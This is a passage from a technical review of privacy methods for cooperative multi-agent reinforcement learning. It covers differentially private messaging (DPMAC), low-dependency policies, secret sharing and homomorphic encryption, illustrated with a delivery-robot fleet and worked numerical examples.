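The sender's network maps the agent's observation and action to a normal distribution with a learned mean and variance. The agent draws a random vector from it, adds privacy noise with a fixed variance σ², and sends the result. Because the network trains with the noise in place, it can compensate by reducing its own variance. If the most useful message would have a variance of 4 and the privacy noise has a variance of 3, the network can learn a variance of 1. If the privacy noise has a variance of 10, the total exceeds 4 even if the network's own variance is zero. The network also can't offset the noise by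 sending larger numbers, because the method caps the norm of the message vector at C.

The receiver uses attention to combine incoming messages. Training passes errors back through the receiver to the sender, so the receiver adapts to the amount of noise without an explicit correction formula.

Zhao and colleagues prove that an agent's messages in one step satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

σ² = 14 k s² C² α / (βε), where α = 1 + ln(1/δ) / (ε(1 − β)).

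Here k is the number of recipients, s is the share of its recorded steps the agent samples to build a message, and β is a constant between 0 and 1. The theorem also requires the noise to be large enough and the sampled share small enough. For small ε, reducing ε by a factor of ten raises the variance almost a hundredfold.

The variance also grows with k, so sending to 99 recipients takes about 20 times the variance of sending to 5. The factor k appears because the proof treats the message to each recipient as a separate noisy output and adds up the privacy losses. This is right if robot 12 draws fresh noise for every copy, because 99 recipients who pooled their copies could average most of the noise away. In DPMAC's pseudocode, however, the sender draws the noise once and sends everyone the same vector, so 99 copies reveal no more than one. The factor k is therefore unnecessary, and broadcasting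 to the whole fleet needs no more noise than sending to one neighbour.

The pseudocode also departs from the theorem in a way that weakens the guarantee. It computes each message from the agent's current observation and action, with no random sampling of past steps, so the reduction in noise from s doesn't apply. The standard formula for Gaussian noise, which Zhu and colleagues give in their survey, then requires a standard deviation of

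2C √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, the standard Gaussian mechanism adds noise with a standard deviation of 8.7C to every number in a message whose Euclidean norm is at most C. A receiver trying to tell apart two opposite messages of norm C would be right about 55% of the time.

### Which records the noise protects

DPMAC protects one transition at a time, meaning what an agent observed and did in a single step. The main theorem gives each step its own privacy budget, ε. A corollary extends the same ε to a whole episode of T steps if the noise variance is T times larger. This raises the standard deviation of the noise 6.3-fold in a 40-step game, and would raise it 190-fold in a delivery fleet's one-hour shift of 36,000 steps.

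Even the stronger version hides only a single step. At ten steps per second, a robot that waits ten minutes outside a clinic records 6,000 steps there. An observer who cannot tell where the robot was at any particular step might still learn where it spent the ten minutes. *Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Qiao and Wang, 2024) protects whole trajectories instead, but its theory covers games between two opponents, not cooperating teams that exchange learned messages.

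DPMAC's guarantee also covers only the messages. Zhao and colleagues built the method on MADDPG, so training still pools every agent's raw data.

### How DPMAC performed

Zhao and colleagues tested DPMAC on three small tasks, with five training runs for each setting and δ = 10⁻⁴. In navigation, three agents had to reach landmarks without colliding. In the second task, each agent knew only the other agent's target. In the third, three predators chased two faster prey. They also added privacy noise to the incoming messages of TarMAC and I2C, which had no protection of their own. The table compares each method with MADDPG, whose agents send no messages.

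| Method | Navigation | Partner's target | Predators and prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| TarMAC and I2C, no noise | Better | Similar | Better |
| DPMAC, no noise | Better | Better | Better |
| TarMAC, ε = 1 | Better | Similar | Worse |
| I2C, ε = 1 | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| DPMAC, ε = 1 | Better | Similar | Better |
| TarMAC and I2C, ε = 0.1 | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| DPMAC, ε = 0.1 | Better | Similar | Better |
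| DPMAC, ε = 0.1 for the whole episode | Better | Similar | Worse |

DPMAC performs better under noise than methods that don't account for it. With a privacy budget of ε = 0.01, its performance dropped clearly only in the predator game, where it nearly failed to learn when that budget had to cover a whole episode.

The second task is the most informative, because an agent that receives no messages can't know its own target. Without noise, DPMAC beat agents that didn't communicate there, but with noise it only matched them, so the protection removed the benefit of communicating. In the other two tasks, it is unclear how much the noisy messages contributed. In the predator game, DPMAC did better at ε = 0.1 and ε = 1 than with no noise. Zhao and colleagues suggest that private messages can encourage better cooperation. The agents may instead have learned to manage largely without the messages,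 and the noise merely helped training. Testing a version of DPMAC that received pure noise would have distinguished between these explanations.

Results from Tessera and colleagues make this explanation more plausible. They added noise to agents' observations in two similar tasks, and performance fell less in the task where actions depended less on observations. They warn that agents that rely on learned conventions can seem robust to noise because they hardly use their inputs.

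### Planning to need less information

A designer can also choose conventions deliberately. Chen and colleagues study teams whose agents report their positions to each other at every step. A trusted planner with access to every agent's model computes their policies in advance. The agents then hide their movements from each other during execution.

An agent reports its true position with some probability and otherwise reports another position it could have reached from its last reported position, so the false reports form a plausible path. The guarantee covers the whole trajectory but hides differences in at most k steps, with k = 3 in the main experiment. Each of those steps may change the odds by a factor of at most e^(ε/3), so the reports carry little information. At ε = 1, an agent with five possible next positions would report the true one about 26% of the time, compared with 20% for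 a random pick.

In that experiment, two agents had to pass each other through one of two narrow corridors. Ordinary policies succeeded in 99% of runs with truthful reports and 13% with private ones. Chen and colleagues then trained policies with a penalty on the total correlation of the agents' behaviour, a measure of how much the agents depend on each other. If two agents pick corridors at random but never pick the same one, each choice has one bit of uncertainty and so does the pair, so the total correlation is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If each agent always uses its own corridor, the total correlation is zero and neither needs to know where the other is. The policies trained with the penalty succeeded in 92% of runs with private reports at ε = 1.

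A second test used four servers that had to coordinate repairs without too many being offline at once. The low-dependency policies succeeded more than 87% of the time even under the strongest privacy setting. With truthful reports, they finished in 3 to 6 steps, compared with 30 to 40 for ordinary policies, which waited for particular combinations of teammates' states.

These results show that a team can perform well under strong privacy if the task allows its agents to act almost independently. They are weaker evidence for the value of private communication, because Chen and colleagues did not test a team that sends no messages, which might have done equally well with perfect privacy. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may have no good policies that let agents act this independently. For example, the delivery fleet could assign each robot its own side of a square in advance,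 but a robot could not learn from such a rule that a bridge has just closed.

### Newer ways of adding noise

Several studies since DPMAC have reduced how much noise degrades performance, though they protect averages, parameters or strategies, not learned messages. *Optimizing Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Learning with Generalized Correlated Noise* (2025) addresses the way independent noise from many agents accumulates as it spreads through a network. Agents can reduce it by choosing noise that cancels. For example, if robots A and B hold 3 and 4 and agree on the random number 50, A can send 53 and B can send −46, which still sum to 7. An eavesdropper learns little from either message alone, but B can remove A's noise. Earlier work created such noise only between neighbours, while the 2025 method designs it for the whole graph.

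Koskela and Kulkarni (2025), in *Differential Privacy of Decentralized Learning*, analyse gossip averaging, in which agents average values with their neighbours, when every agent adds its own Gaussian noise. They find a condition under which the formal privacy guarantee matches that of a trusted central aggregator, and a designer can check whether a given network meets it.

*Communication-Efficient Differentially Private Gradient Tracking for Distributed Optimization via Local Updates* (2026) proves that the total ε for all the agents' messages stays finite, even over infinitely many rounds. The effect of one agent's private data fades quickly enough for the privacy losses to form a convergent series, as when successive rounds add 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, for a total of 1. This suits agents that solve one fixed problem together, but a delivery robot collects new private observations at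 every step, so its losses need not shrink. *To What Extent Can Inherent Communication Noise Guarantee Privacy* (2026) also proves a bounded total, for agents moving in formation, using only the natural noise of the radio channel. It protects the agents' private control preferences but not their positions.

Noise also cannot always provide both strong privacy and accurate results. *Differentially Private Equilibrium Finding in Polymatrix Games* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) studies players on a graph who play small games with their neighbours and exchange noisy strategies to keep their payoffs private. If an observer can read every channel, any method that keeps the average gain a player could make by changing strategy below 1/112 must have a privacy loss ε of at least about 0.55, however many players there are. If the observer can read only a bounded number of channels, both the error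 and ε can shrink towards zero as the number of players grows. This supports limiting how many channels any one observer can read.

Chiu and Hale (2026), in *The Cost of Differential Privacy in Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games*, prove that privacy noise always reduces performance when the agents' objectives are similar enough, as they are in a delivery fleet with one shared reward. The noise can help an agent whose objectives conflict with the others'.

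### Adding up secrets

Cryptography can let a team compute an exact result without revealing the inputs. In additive secret sharing, each agent splits its number into random pieces and gives one piece to each teammate. For example, three robots holding 3, 5 and 4 could split their numbers using arithmetic modulo 101, in which 101 counts as 0.

| Owner | Piece kept by or sent to A | Piece kept by or sent to B | Piece kept by or sent to C |
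|---|---|---|---|
| A, holding 3 | 40 | 77 | 88 |
| B, holding 5 | 12 | 60 | 34 |
| C, holding 4 | 95 | 20 | 91 |
| Total on the circle | 46 | 56 | 11 |

Each robot announces its column total. The totals add up to 113, which is 12 on the circle, the correct sum. Any two pieces of a number reveal nothing about it. But A can subtract its own 3 from the sum and learn that B's and C's numbers add up to 9. In a team of two, this would reveal the other robot's number. Secure computation hides the inputs except for what the output implies about them.

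Gohari, Hale and Topcu (2023), in *Privacy-Engineered Value Decomposition Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use this technique for training. They start from VDN, a method that scores a joint action by adding up the agents' individual scores. To update its own network, an agent needs its own data and one number that depends on the whole team:

error = r + Σᵢ mᵢ, where mᵢ = γ × (agent i's best next score) − (agent i's current score).

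If agent i's best next score is 10, its current score is 8 and γ is 0.9, then mᵢ is 1. The agents keep their experience in local buffers, agree on which records to train on, and use secret sharing to compute the sum of the mᵢ. Each agent then updates its own network. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as in central training.

Finally, each agent caps the influence of every record on its update and adds Gaussian noise, a standard technique called DP-SGD. The protected record is in effect one episode in an agent's replay buffer, and the privacy budget covers all of training. This limits what someone can infer about past experience from the trained networks or the actions they choose. Teammates still see the exact sums, because the agents add the noise afterwards.

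Gohari and colleagues tested the method in a StarCraft battle of three units against three. Local training and secret sharing performed about as well as ordinary VDN, and better than independent learners. With noise at ε = 2.90 and δ = 4.9 × 10⁻⁴, training was unstable, so the researchers repeatedly saved the best networks and penalised later ones for moving away from them. The saved networks reached about 80% of VDN's win rate.

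They did not measure the traffic, which would be heavy in a large team. For every training record, each of 100 robots would send 99 pieces and one broadcast, or 9,900 pieces and 100 broadcasts in total. The pieces must be sent separately because each recipient must get a different one. The agents exchange nothing once training ends.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. For example, it can add an encrypted 3 and an encrypted 5 to get an encrypted 8, which only the holder of the key can decrypt. *PP-MARL* (Yuan, Chung and Fu, 2022) presents a training method that keeps the amount of encrypted data small. Each agent stores its own observations, actions and rewards and has a local critic that condenses them into a single score. A central critic receives only these scores and combines them into a value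 for the whole team.

This kind of encryption supports addition and multiplication, but most neural networks also need steps such as setting negative numbers to zero. In the interactive version of PP-MARL, a device with the key decrypts the intermediate results, performs those steps and re-encrypts the output. A second version avoids these extra exchanges by restricting the central critic to linear operations. A third version adds random noise to the scores.

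Yuan and colleagues tested these versions with three simulated drones that had to cover three places. They measured privacy by training an attacker to infer private data from what the agents shared, so a higher attacker error means better protection.

| Method | Attacker's error | Places covered per episode | Traffic (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learners, nothing shared | 0.23 | 5.5 | 0 |
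| MADDPG, everything shared | 0 | 6.9 | 0.34 |
| PP-MARL, scores shared | 0.064 | 9.4 | 0.03 |
| PP-MARL with noise | 0.20 | 8.3 | 0.03 |
| PP-MARL, interactive encryption | 0.23 | 9.4 | 1.03 |
| PP-MARL, linear encryption | 0.23 | 8.8 | 0.03 |

An attacker who sees nothing has an error of 0.23, so an attacker could infer a good deal from the scores alone, even though each was a single number. Encryption restored full protection by this measure. The interactive version kept the team's performance but used 34 times as much traffic and about 20 times as much energy in training. The linear version avoided most of this extra traffic and energy use but lost some performance. Yuan and colleagues prefer encryption to noise if the central computer has power to spare, and they recommend the interactive version only for powerful devices. They tested three drones and leave large or changing teams for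 future work.

Reinforcement learning is also hard to encrypt because many algorithms repeatedly pick the action with the highest score, and comparing encrypted numbers is difficult. *Efficient Implementation of Reinforcement Learning over Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) uses algorithms that need no comparisons and shows one converging in a small grid world. In March 2026, the University of Technology Sydney announced what it calls the first deep reinforcement learning system that learns and acts while its users' data stay encrypted (UTS, 2026). Neither result shows what a team of 100 agents exchanging messages ten times a second would need.

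Encryption can also keep agents from reading the messages they relay. *AgentCrypt* (2025) gives the example of a credit score that passes through three intermediary agents, none of which can read it. Robot B could likewise carry an encrypted message from A to C. But B could merge A's message with its own, as the graph networks and ExpoComm's agents do, only if the agents used homomorphic encryption. *Faithful and Privacy-Preserving Implementation of Average Consensus* (2025) computes plain averages this way, combining homomorphic encryption with secret sharing. Attention and other learned ways of merging messages involve the same kinds of steps that gave encryption a high overhead in PP-MARL.
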